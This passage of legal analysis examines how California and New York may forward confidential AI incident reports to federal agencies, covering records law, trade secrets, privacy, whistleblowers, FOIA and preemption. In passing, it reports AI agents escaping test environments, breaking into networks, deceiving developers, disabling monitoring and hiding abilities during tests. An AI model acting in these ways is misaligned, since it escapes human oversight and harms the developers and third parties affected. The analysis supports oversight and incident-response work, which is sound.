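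The court held in *Ardon* that an agency does not waive the exemption by accidentally disclosing a document, but it warned agencies not to relabel deliberate disclosures as mistakes. Judges can consider what precautions an agency took and how promptly it tried to get the document back.

The Public Records Act protects some documents that fall outside SB 53's exemption. It exempts records of complaints to, and investigations by, the Attorney General and Cal OES, as well as critical infrastructure information voluntarily given to Cal OES. A developer's letter about an event below the reporting threshold might qualify under one of these provisions, and a staff analysis of an incident might qualify as an investigative record. Cal OES could lose these exemptions too by disclosing the documents to a member of the public.

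### New York's records law and ethics rule

New York's exemptions are also permissive. Under *N.Y. Public Officers Law Section 87*, an agency "may deny access" to records that a statute exempts. The state's Freedom of Information Law has no counterpart to California's waiver section, and the RAISE Act expressly exempts reports that the DFS office has forwarded. The office can therefore withhold its own copy without a promise of confidentiality from the federal agency.

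Correspondence about a report is less protected from disclosure. New York's Freedom of Information Law has an exemption for communications between agencies, but the state's highest court held in *Town of Waterford v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation* (2012) that the exemption does not cover exchanges with a federal agency, because the law defines an agency as a state or municipal body. If the DFS office's staff emailed CISA their opinion of a developer's account of an incident, the office would need another exemption to withhold the email.

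Developers can also ask for trade secret protection when they file. The department's regulation, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 3.7*, predates the DFS office but applies to anyone who submits records to the department. The developer must make the request in writing and give reasons. The department must then keep the records separate from its other records and withhold them until 15 days after it makes a final decision that they do not qualify.

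If a member of the public asks for the records, the department must notify the developer, which has ten business days to defend its claim. The department then has seven business days to decide. The developer or the requester may appeal within the department and then go to court. The developer generally has the burden of proving that the records qualify.

This procedure covers only public disclosure, so it gives the developer no say over forwarding. A developer could have ten business days to oppose a newspaper's request for its report, yet receive no warning before the report went to the FBI. Requesting protection still helps, because it shows the DFS office, and any federal agency that receives a copy, which passages the company considers secret.

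New York's ethics rule for state employees, *N.Y. Public Officers Law Section 74*, also provides that no state officer or employee "should disclose confidential information" acquired in the course of official duties. Taken literally, this would prohibit even a transfer that the RAISE Act permits, but the rule governs the conduct of individuals, and an employee who sends a report on the DFS office's instructions is carrying out the office's statutory powers. An employee who sent the FBI a report that the office had decided to withhold would be in a much weaker position, because the sharing clause gives the discretion to the office. A written record of each decision would protect the employee who carries it out.

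California's nearest equivalent is a Government Code provision that makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential information for financial gain. It would not affect a transfer to a federal agency for public safety reasons.

### Trade secrets

An incident report does not have to contain a trade secret, since the statutes require only a short description. But a developer that explains how a model evaded monitoring might reveal valuable details of the developer's security, and a summary of risks from internal use could describe capabilities that competitors do not know about.

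Federal law gives companies a civil claim for misappropriation of trade secrets and makes stealing them a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(a), neither rule prohibits "any otherwise lawful activity conducted by a governmental entity" of the United States, a state or a locality. The federal Trade Secrets Act, a separate criminal statute, applies to federal employees, so it does not restrict the state official who sends the report.

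The words "otherwise lawful" mean that the exception protects a transfer only if other law permits it. It should cover incident reports in both states and internal-use risk summaries in New York. If Cal OES forwarded such a summary without authority, it could not rely on the exception, but the developer would still have to prove misappropriation. To convict an official of ordinary trade secret theft, a prosecutor would have to show that the official meant to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, which is implausible when the recipient is the FBI.

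State trade secret law leads to a similar result. California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act applies to government agencies as well as companies. An agency can be liable if it discloses a secret without the owner's express or implied consent when it knows, or should know, that it has a duty to keep the secret. SB 53's closing provisions, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, leave this liability intact.

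But any duty Cal OES has to protect an incident report must be consistent with SB 53's sharing clause. The developer files the report knowing that the office may send it to the federal government, so the developer would struggle to show that the office had a duty not to. California also gives public employees immunity for decisions within their discretion. Its courts have generally limited that immunity to considered policy choices, so it might not protect an official who chose to forward a report and then carelessly sent it to the wrong address.

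New York has not adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Under its common law, a plaintiff must show that the defendant used the secret in breach of an agreement, a confidential relationship or a duty, or obtained it by improper means. A transfer under the RAISE Act's sharing clause should not meet that test. The DFS office also faces less legal risk than Cal OES when it forwards internal-use risk summaries, because New York's clause expressly covers them.

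### Whether forwarding takes the developer's property

A developer that could not prove misappropriation might argue that the state had taken its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this rule. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data about its pesticides to register them for sale. The company challenged a law that let the agency disclose some of the data publicly and use the data when considering competitors' applications.

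The outcome depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed confidentiality for material that applicants marked as trade secrets, so the Court held that disclosing or using that material could be a taking. Companies that applied after Congress changed the statute in 1978 knew what the agency could do with their data, and the Court found that they had no reasonable expectation of greater secrecy. It reached the same conclusion about data submitted before 1972, when the statute contained no such guarantee.

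Developers that file incident reports resemble the companies that applied after 1978, because both AI laws give notice of the sharing before anyone files. That notice is the states' most obvious defence to a takings claim, though later cases have weakened the defence.

Monsanto received a registration that allowed it to sell pesticides in exchange for its data. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require reports without granting a licence. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the ability to sell raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court had already rejected a similar defence of a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to submit ingredient lists, which the state could then publish. The court held the law unconstitutional even though companies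 knew its terms in advance. A developer could cite both cases to argue that a state cannot eliminate property rights simply by announcing that it will ignore them.

The states' better defence is that the transfer is confidential. In *Monsanto*, the Court treated the right to exclude others as central to a trade secret's value, and Massachusetts threatened that right by planning to publish. If the FBI keeps a report from competitors and the public, the developer still has its secret. The developer's claim would be much stronger if a federal agency published the report, although it might then have to argue over whether the state or the federal government was responsible.

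California's internal-use risk summaries most closely resemble the data that Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, because developers submit them through a mechanism that the statute describes as confidential and the sharing clause does not mention them. Even so, the usual remedy for a taking is compensation, and the Court in *Monsanto* held that a company could not block the disclosures if it could sue for compensation afterwards. A takings claim is therefore unlikely to stop a transfer, but the possibility of having to pay gives Cal OES a reason to obtain a sharing agreement before it sends a document containing valuable secrets.

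### Personal data

An incident report may identify the person who misused a model, someone who was injured or the employee who discovered the problem. California's Information Practices Act of 1977 prohibits state agencies from disclosing personal information in a way that links it to the individual unless an exception applies, a rule the Supreme Court of California quoted in *Ardon*. The prohibition covers transfers to other parts of government as well as disclosures to the public.

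The exceptions suit some federal agencies better than others:

- **The FBI.** An agency may give personal information to a law enforcement agency that needs it to investigate unlawful activity.
- **Sector regulators.** The same exception covers regulatory agencies, but the act defines them as certain state departments and the agencies, including federal ones, that regulate financial institutions. A federal banking regulator qualifies, but an energy or medicines regulator does not.
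- **CISA.** An agency may send information to any federal body when state or federal law requires it, but SB 53 only permits forwarding. CISA is not primarily a law enforcement agency, so Cal OES may have no exception that routinely covers it.

Cal OES could use an exception for compelling circumstances that affect a person's health or safety, but it would have to notify the individual whose information it disclosed. An exception for transfers that "another agency" needs for its statutory duties probably does not cover federal agencies, because the act generally uses "agency" to mean a state body.

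SB 53 makes its duties cumulative with those under other laws, which weakens the argument that its sharing clause overrides these limits because it is newer and more specific. Cal OES can also comply with both statutes by removing names that the recipient does not need. CISA can usually work out how an attack happened without knowing who reported it. A suspect's name matters more to the FBI, which can receive it under the law enforcement exception. Cal OES should record what it sends and to whom, because the Information Practices Act requires agencies to account for many disclosures and allows people harmed by a violation to sue.

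New York's Personal Privacy Protection Law is easier to satisfy. It too prohibits agencies from disclosing personal information unless an exception applies, but one exception covers disclosures that a statute specifically authorises. The RAISE Act's sharing clause provides that authority if federal agencies are "governmental entities". The privacy law supports that reading, because its definition of a "governmental unit" includes any governmental entity that performs a function for the federal government. The DFS office could not rely as easily on the law's exception for law enforcement, which requires the receiving agency to have requested the record and so would not cover a report the office sent to the FBI unprompted.

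### Protecting a whistleblower's identity

An employee who reports a danger may be fired if the employer finds out. California gives the most protection to employees who call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Section 1102.7 of the California Labor Code requires the Attorney General to refer these calls, so the Information Practices Act should allow the Attorney General to pass one to a federal agency.

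The duty to keep a caller's identity confidential applies only "during the initial review". The section does not define when that review ends, and California could not easily enforce the duty against a federal agency. If the Attorney General wants the FBI to protect a name throughout an investigation, he or she can either get the FBI to promise that or leave the name out.

If an employee writes to the Attorney General instead, the Information Practices Act still restricts disclosure of the employee's name. However, the Act's law enforcement exception would let the Attorney General give the name to the FBI if investigators needed it.

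The hotline may be even more useful to employees whose jobs do not concern catastrophic risk. As LawAI explains, California protects any employee from retaliation for reporting a violation of SB 53, but the sharing clause covers reports only from "covered employees". A software engineer outside the safety team might therefore send the Attorney General a letter that the clause does not authorise anyone to forward. If the engineer called the hotline instead, the Attorney General would have to refer the call.

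Removing a name may not conceal who made a report. In January 2026, LawAI identified only two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI. Few people at either company would have attended a particular safety meeting or worked on a particular evaluation, so an investigator who asked the company about that meeting or evaluation could accidentally reveal the source. LawAI notes that the state can fine an employer only $10,000 per violation for retaliating, although the employee can also sue. Before sending a report, the Attorney General could ask the employee which details would identify them, and ask the FBI not to mention those details to the company.

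The RAISE Act has no special rule for whistleblowers' identities. It does not require an incident report to name the person filing it, so an employee could report anonymously if the DFS office's system allows it. If the employee gives a name, the office can withhold it from the public on the ground that releasing it would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. The sharing clause would probably still allow the office to include the name in a report to a federal agency, but nothing requires it to, and it should ask the employee first.

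## Which federal agencies can receive a report and act on it

The FBI, CISA and the federal regulators of banking, energy and medicine can all accept an incident report from a state without new legislation, but what they can do with it depends on the incident. The FBI needs a possible crime or a threat to national security, CISA usually needs a threat to a computer system, and a sector regulator needs a connection with its industry. A report that a model had deceived its developer might not give any of them much basis to act. The Commerce Department's AI centre would be better placed to understand such a report, but it cannot order a developer to do anything.

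In October 2026 the White House began building a separate process under which AI companies report directly to federal officials. The process places no duty on the state offices.

### The FBI

A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 533, lets the US Attorney General appoint officials to detect and prosecute federal crimes. Justice Department regulations make the FBI responsible for investigating those crimes, except those assigned to another agency. Neither the statute nor the regulations restrict who may supply the information. Under the Attorney General's 2008 guidelines for the FBI's domestic operations, agents can open a preliminary investigation based on an allegation, but need a firmer factual basis for a full one. The "short and plain statement" in an incident report would often be enough for a preliminary investigation. Prosecutors could then use a grand jury subpoena to obtain the logs and model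 outputs that the report leaves out.

Some critical safety incidents would involve an obvious federal crime, while others might involve none.

| Type of incident | Possible federal crimes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of model weights, causing injury | Computer hacking, trade secret theft, economic espionage | Identifying the thief |
| Catastrophic risk that does harm | Weapons offences, hacking, extortion | Proving a person's intent if the model acted alone |
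| Loss of control that causes injury | Possibly none | Nobody may have intended the act |
| Deception of the developer | Probably none | The developer gave the model access to its own systems |

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires proof that an attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded authorised access. The paper argues that no party is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself.

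That is a serious obstacle when an agent breaks into a company that nobody told it to attack, but much less of one when a criminal directs the model, because the criminal supplies the intent. An employee who discovered an agent inside another company's network and let it continue might also have committed a crime, although prosecutors would be testing a new legal theory.

An FBI agent would therefore want to know who instructed the model and when the developer learned what it was doing. Incident reports are not required to include either fact, so a state office that had these facts, and the authority to share them, could make a report much more useful by adding them.

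The FBI also investigates foreign espionage, even if no one is ever prosecuted. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, agents could try to find out what it had taken and warn other developers. Federal law also makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological weapon, so the FBI can investigate before anyone uses one. The FBI could therefore act on some dangers that the state laws don't require developers to report.

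### CISA

CISA has the most explicit authority to exchange information with states. Under 6 U.S.C. 659, its operations centre is a federal civilian interface for sharing information about cybersecurity risks and incidents with non-federal bodies, including state governments. The centre can also provide technical help on request. Cal OES could forward a report about an attack on a water utility and, in the same message, ask CISA to help the utility.

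A draft national response plan published by CISA (2025) separates "threat response," which means finding and stopping the attacker, from "asset response," which means helping victims secure their systems and finding others at risk. A 2016 presidential directive put the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, in charge of threat response and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, in charge of asset response. It also told the first federal agency that learned of a cyber incident to notify the others quickly. So a state does not have to choose correctly between the FBI and CISA, though sending the report to both would save time.

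CISA's authority does not clearly cover every AI incident. Its governing statute defines an incident as an event that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network meets that definition, but a chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen does not. A model that deceives its developer may meet it by disabling the software that monitors the model, since that could compromise the developer's system, but probably does not if it only hides its abilities during a test.

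CISA also helps protect critical infrastructure from physical threats, so it could warn chemical plants about a planned attack that involved no hacking. But it generally cannot order an AI developer to hand over its logs or stop running a model.

Two other federal laws affect how much information companies give CISA, but neither needs to change before CISA can read a report from a state. In November, infrastructure operators asked Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). The rule that would put CIRCIA's mandatory critical infrastructure reporting into effect was still awaiting White House review that month (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

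### Regulators of banks, energy and medicine

Sector regulators have powers over the companies that an incident affects, and sometimes over the AI developer as a supplier to them.

Federal banking regulators have the most direct route to a developer. They can examine banks and order them to stop unsafe practices, and under the Bank Service Company Act they can also examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank. A developer whose model processed a bank's transactions might therefore have to answer a banking regulator's questions about that work, though not about its other products.

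A bank must notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a sufficiently serious computer security incident, so the regulator may already know what happened at the bank when a state report arrives. The regulator could still learn from the report what the model did, which would help it decide whether to warn other banks that use the model. The DFS office is part of a banking regulator, so it is well placed to judge when a report would help in this way.

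In energy, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, including cybersecurity standards. The Department of Energy can issue emergency orders to protect the grid after the president declares a grid security emergency. For electronic attacks, the statute requires a "malicious act", and it is debatable whether an AI agent that nobody directed can commit one. If it can't, the department could probably still act under an older emergency power, which covers electricity shortages from a wider range of causes. Neither agency regulates AI developers as such.

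The Food and Drug Administration could act if an incident involved a medical device that relied on a frontier model, and it can order a recall if the device is dangerous. If a model had given a user dangerous medical advice, the agency would first have to establish that the model was a medical device.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be the civil agency most likely to take action against a developer. It can sue companies in most industries for unfair or deceptive practices, and a report might show that a company's public claims about the security of its tests were false. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organisation METR over agents that escaped their test environments, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). A developer would have more reason to object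 if a state forwarded its report to the FTC than if the state forwarded it to CISA.

### The Commerce Department's AI centre

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The center still used the name CAISI in May 2026. On September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

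CAISI can accept a report because NIST, which it is part of, may work with states, companies and other federal agencies on technical standards. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan also gave the centre a role in preparing for AI incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) explains that the plan called for adding AI to existing incident response practices, with NIST and the centre working with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards and response frameworks. The plan cannot, however, give the centre power over private companies.

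The centre is useful for its technical knowledge. If Cal OES received a report that a model had deceived its developer, CAISI's staff might be able to judge whether the behaviour increased the risk of a catastrophe. They could compare the incident with others or, if the developer agreed, run tests, but they could not order the developer to withdraw the model.

A state should also ask who would see a report sent to CAISSI. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which also describes concerns about the centre's independence. A state can still send a report, but a promise from CAISSI should specify whether White House staff may read it.

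### The White House's reporting process

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in the autumn to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. Ferguson leads it with Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael and personnel director Scott Kupor. Stan reports that the Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff and has no statutory authority or budget.

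On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted visa applications on a government website, the Force announced that companies must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the Force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the announcement as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

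The statement has political weight but probably no legal force of its own. A president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose a duty on private companies, and a task force without statutory powers cannot create one by announcing it. Fischer and Presta found at the end of November that federal law still did not clearly require companies to report AI breakouts. But a company that ignored the Force could lose the goodwill of officials who influence federal contracts and investigations.

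The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on October 15. That began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael was assigned to build a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. According to a White House account, participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Michael was still working on reporting protocols with AI companies in mid-November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the software company's website.

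The October 9 obligation and the process assigned to Michael both apply to companies. Neither requires Cal OES or the DFS office to send reports or gives them new legal power to do so. Michael could choose to accept reports from states, but the state sharing clauses would still determine which documents the states could send.

California's clause covers "the federal government", which is broad enough to include the Force, a White House task force. But the definition that protects Cal OES from waiving its public records exemption refers to people who work for federal agencies, and somebody could argue that the Force is not an agency. Cal OES could avoid this argument by sending the report to one of the Force's leaders at the agency where that person works, such as the Department of War.

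### The federal practices for control incidents

On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The reporting practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. In its press release, the NSA "strongly" encourages organisations to adopt the ten practices (NSA, 2026), but there is no penalty for not doing so.

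The document defines two kinds of event:

- **Control incident:** one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator set to limit the task or ensure human oversight.
- **Control near-miss:** an event that does not become a control incident but presents a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. For example, if an agent obeys a malicious instruction that an attacker hid in a web page, the result is not primarily a control incident. The definition does not require harm, or even an effect outside the company. The NSA's press release describes the actions more narrowly, as having "real-world impacts", but the document's own definition is more authoritative.

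The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's network causes both, while one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident. The distinction gives CISA a way to discuss events that fit poorly within its cyber role, although guidance cannot expand the powers Congress gave the agency.

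These categories overlap only partly with the states' definition of a critical safety incident.

| Event | Critical safety incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals model weights and somebody is injured | Yes | No, unless an agent also acted without instructions |
| A user directs a model to help make a biological weapon that kills more than 50 people | Yes | Probably not |
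| An uninstructed agent breaks into a company, with no injury and little damage | Usually no | Yes |
| An agent nearly escapes from a test environment | Usually no | A near-miss |

Most of what happened in 2026 falls in the third row. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' threshold. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many AI researchers think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from test environments over the summer. If companies follow the federal practices, federal agencies could learn about many events that companies never report to Cal OES. The state reports would remain important for theft and misuse, where a human is usually to blame.

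Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the practices create channels for companies to share information about incidents and near-misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. Hoefer contrasts them with the Force's broader interest in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The practices are meant for organisations that train, evaluate or deploy agents, not for state offices holding confidential reports. State officials could still contact the same agencies and use the federal terms to describe an incident.

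Neither state could easily designate the practices as a substitute for its own reporting rules. The practices focus on agents that act without instructions, so they would leave out some thefts of model weights and some deliberate misuse. They would therefore probably fail the substantial equivalence test.

The federal arrangements are also unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November 2 bulletin, lists two areas for future work: sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. It does not mention the responsibilities of state agencies.

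### Limits on liability for companies that report

A candid report can help prevent the next incident, but as Hoefer points out, it can also help a regulator, prosecutor or private plaintiff prove what a company knew and when. The Force appears to have responded to this problem in November. Emergent reports that it advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, possibly longer, for AI companies that voluntarily disclose critical incidents. Officials reportedly worried that existing enforcement standards were discouraging companies from sharing information. The article gives inconsistent dates for the meeting, and its account of the policy should be confirmed against an official document.

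Even if the account is accurate, the advice does not give anyone legal immunity. Federal agencies generally have discretion over which violations to pursue, so they could follow the advice without new legislation, but they could also stop following it. The Force cannot cancel a penalty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, or stop an injured person from suing.

It is unclear whether a company would receive the benefits of voluntary disclosure when a state forwards its report. A federal agency could reasonably decide that the disclosure was not voluntary, because the law required the company to file with the state and the agency received the report from the state. A company that expects California to share its report therefore has a reason to contact the relevant federal agency first.

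The advice poses a difficulty for the states because it concerns enforcement by agencies, each of which may apply it differently. Before forwarding a report to the FTC or a sector regulator, a state office could ask whether the agency would treat the developer as having reported voluntarily. Neither sharing clause requires the state to ask, but the answer could affect how much developers are willing to tell the state next time.

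### Whether federal officials could demand a report

The Constitution does not let the federal government order state officials to run a federal programme. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local law enforcement officers check the backgrounds of gun buyers. A federal law that made Cal OES investigate AI incidents on CISA's behalf would probably fail for the same reason.

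A law that only required Cal OES to send copies of its reports would be harder to judge. The majority in *Printz* treated laws that only required states to provide information as a separate issue, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted in a separate opinion that the Court had not decided whether such laws were valid. Congress could avoid the question by requiring the reports as a condition of a federal grant, within the limits on such conditions.

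Subpoenas are a better-established tool for federal officials, who can use them to seek documents a state already has without making its officials administer anything. In *Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. DEA* (2017), Oregon law barred the Drug Enforcement Administration from obtaining records in a state prescription database without a court order. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the agency's statutory subpoena power overrode that requirement. In 2022, the First Circuit enforced a similar subpoena for records from New Hampshire's database.

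These decisions suggest that a state confidentiality rule would not defeat a valid federal subpoena for an incident report. But the federal official must have a subpoena power that covers the investigation:

- **Federal prosecutors** can use a grand jury subpoena when investigating a possible federal crime. The FBI would normally rely on them to obtain one.
- **The FTC** can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Its statute expressly covers people acting under the authority of state law.
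- **CISA** has a much narrower power, intended mainly to identify the owners of vulnerable systems so that it can warn them.
- **The Super Intelligence Force** has no statutory authority, so it cannot issue a subpoena. CAISSI has no general power to do so either.

A grand jury can investigate on little more than suspicion, but prosecutors could not properly use one to obtain every report a state receives on an ongoing basis. For a single incident, they would often do better to subpoena the developer, which has far more evidence than the state.

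A valid federal subpoena would matter most for California's internal-use risk summaries, because it would give Cal OES the authority to forward them that the sharing clause does not. California's privacy law permits disclosure under compulsory legal process if the agency makes a reasonable attempt to notify the person concerned, unless another law forbids the notice. The waiver rule in the Public Records Act also exempts disclosures that the law requires. An official who wanted to help the FBI but doubted the state could share a document voluntarily might therefore ask for a subpoena.

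### What federal preemption would do

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws that regulate private companies. It could free AI developers from reporting to California and New York, or require them to report to a federal agency instead. An executive order cannot do this by itself, but a federal agency might preempt some state rules by issuing a regulation within powers Congress has already given it.

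The sharing clauses might survive preemption. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court explained that a preemption law must regulate private actors, not give orders to state legislatures. SB 53's reporting duty regulates developers, while its sharing clause governs what state officials may do with reports. If Congress preempted only the reporting duty, Cal OES could still forward the reports it already held and any that developers or the public later filed voluntarily.

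Congress could go further and restrict what states do with the information. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that limited how states and private companies could disclose drivers' personal data. A similar law could bar anyone holding a confidential AI incident report, including a state office, from disclosing it except in specified ways. States could then send reports to federal agencies only if that law allowed it.

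Even if the clauses survived, the states might have few new reports to forward. That would matter less if a new federal agency received the original reports.

### The pending bills in Congress

*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that Congress could plausibly set up an incident reporting regime in response to the recent failures in AI testing. Three proposals before Congress would each create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). Such a regulator would be a natural recipient for state reports, but none of the proposals had become law by December 4.

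Their approaches differ in ways that would affect the use of an incident report:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. A report might help the regulator decide whether a model was dangerous enough to block, but it could not show a breach of a federal standard that did not exist.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. An incident during testing could bear directly on that decision.
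- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of an incident before the state did. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would raise the legal stakes of a candid report.

According to Transformer, none of the three would override stronger state laws. California and New York could therefore keep any reporting duties stronger than the federal ones, along with their sharing clauses. But people could dispute which law is stronger. If a federal law required developers to report every breakout within a week, New York's 72-hour deadline would be stricter but its definition of an incident would be narrower. Congress could prevent that dispute by requiring developers to comply with both laws. It could also settle whether states may forward confidential reports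 by expressly allowing the new regulator to receive them.

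## Whether a forwarded report stays confidential in federal hands

Once the FBI or CISA has a copy of an incident report, federal law determines who else may see it. The agency could probably withhold the details a developer most wants to protect, such as how its security works. But it might have to release the fact that a model escaped and hurt someone, unless the report was part of an investigation. How much stays secret also depends on what the state and the agency put in writing when the state forwards the report.

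### Why the state exemption does not follow the report

FOIA lets anyone request a federal agency's records. In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. A report that Cal OES emails to an FBI agent meets that test as soon as the agent files it.

A federal agency must release a requested record unless one of FOIA's nine exemptions applies, and a state's public records exemption is not among them. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, but that statute must be an act of Congress. Statutes passed since late 2009 must also cite Exemption 3 by its paragraph number, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does.

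*Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) exempts forwarded reports from disclosure only under New York's own records law. The exemption protects the DFS office's copy and any copy the office sends to the state attorney general or a city police department, but the FBI cannot use it to refuse a records request.

A state court order would not be enough to keep a report confidential either. According to the Department of Justice's FOIA guide, a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. HHS* (1990) that a state protective order for trade secrets did not make the documents it covered "privileged" under FOIA.

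FOIA does not cover parts of the White House whose only function is to advise and assist the president. The Super Intelligence Force might be one of them, but FOIA would probably still apply to copies of a report that its leaders kept at their own departments.

### Confidential business information

Developers will rely mainly on Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information" that comes from a person outside the federal government. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, defines a trade secret narrowly, as something directly connected with making a product, and has held that an airbag's performance is not one. For the same reason, a description of what a model can do would probably not be a trade secret, so most of an incident report would have to qualify as confidential commercial information.

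A report does not lose Exemption 4 protection because a state forwarded it. State governments count as persons under FOIA, and the information they submit can concern someone else's business. But the protection depends on the developer's commercial interest, not the state's. In a 2001 case, the Apache Tribe had collected data from oil and gas companies under an agreement with the federal government. A federal judge in Colorado held that the companies could invoke Exemption 4 but the tribe could not.

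A state office's own analysis is harder to protect. In *National Association of Home Builders v. Norton* (2002), the D.C. Circuit refused to treat records of owl sightings as commercial just because government agencies had gathered them under a federal-state agreement. The DFS office's opinion about why a safeguard failed might not be commercial either, except where it repeated the developer's information. If the Commerce Department's AI centre ran its own tests on the model, Exemption 4 would not normally cover the results.

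The requirement that information be commercial could also expose part of the developer's own report to disclosure. The D.C. Circuit held in 2023 that information must be commercial in itself, not just harmful to a business if disclosed. In *Chicago Tribune v. FAA* (1998), a court held that reports of medical emergencies on airline flights were not commercial, because the emergencies were chance events that happened to occur in the air. But the D.C. Circuit accepted that safety reports from a nuclear industry institute were commercial, because disclosure could affect the fortunes of its member power companies.

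An incident report may contain both kinds of material. An explanation of how a developer monitors its models resembles the nuclear safety reports, while a statement that a model escaped and injured two people is closer to the airline emergencies. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material, so a journalist might obtain the statement without the explanation. The "short and plain statement" that both states require could therefore be the least protected part of the report.

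### Whether the developer needs a promise of secrecy

The Supreme Court redefined "confidential" in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Agriculture Department how much individual shops received in food stamp payments. For decades, courts had generally required proof that releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

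The Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary. The Department of Justice's guide collects later cases through the end of 2022. In those cases, the federal trial court in Washington treated a missing assurance as only one factor, while some other courts assumed that the exemption required an assurance. Several refused protection where an agency had announced in advance that it would publish the information. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that an assurance can be implied, for example by an agency's long history of keeping similar records private.

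When a state forwards a report, any assurance of confidentiality the developer received came from the state, and the federal agency may have promised nothing. The developer also knew when it filed that the state could share the report. A requester could cite *Humane Society v. USDA* (2021), in which a judge found that a notice warning of disclosure to other agencies had disclaimed confidentiality.

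That argument should fail because the notice in *Humane Society* also allowed disclosure outside government, including to the media, while the states' sharing clauses allow transfers only within government. In *Department of Justice v. Landano* (1993), the Supreme Court explained that people can speak in confidence even if they know a limited group will hear what they said. A state can avoid the dispute by getting an express promise of confidentiality from the federal agency.

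The agency must also show that it reasonably foresees harm from releasing the report. The federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, look for harm to the submitter's business. A judge in northern California found the loss of secrecy harmful enough by itself. Requesters can sue in Washington, D.C., or in the district where they live, so a state cannot rely on the California judge's more protective approach.

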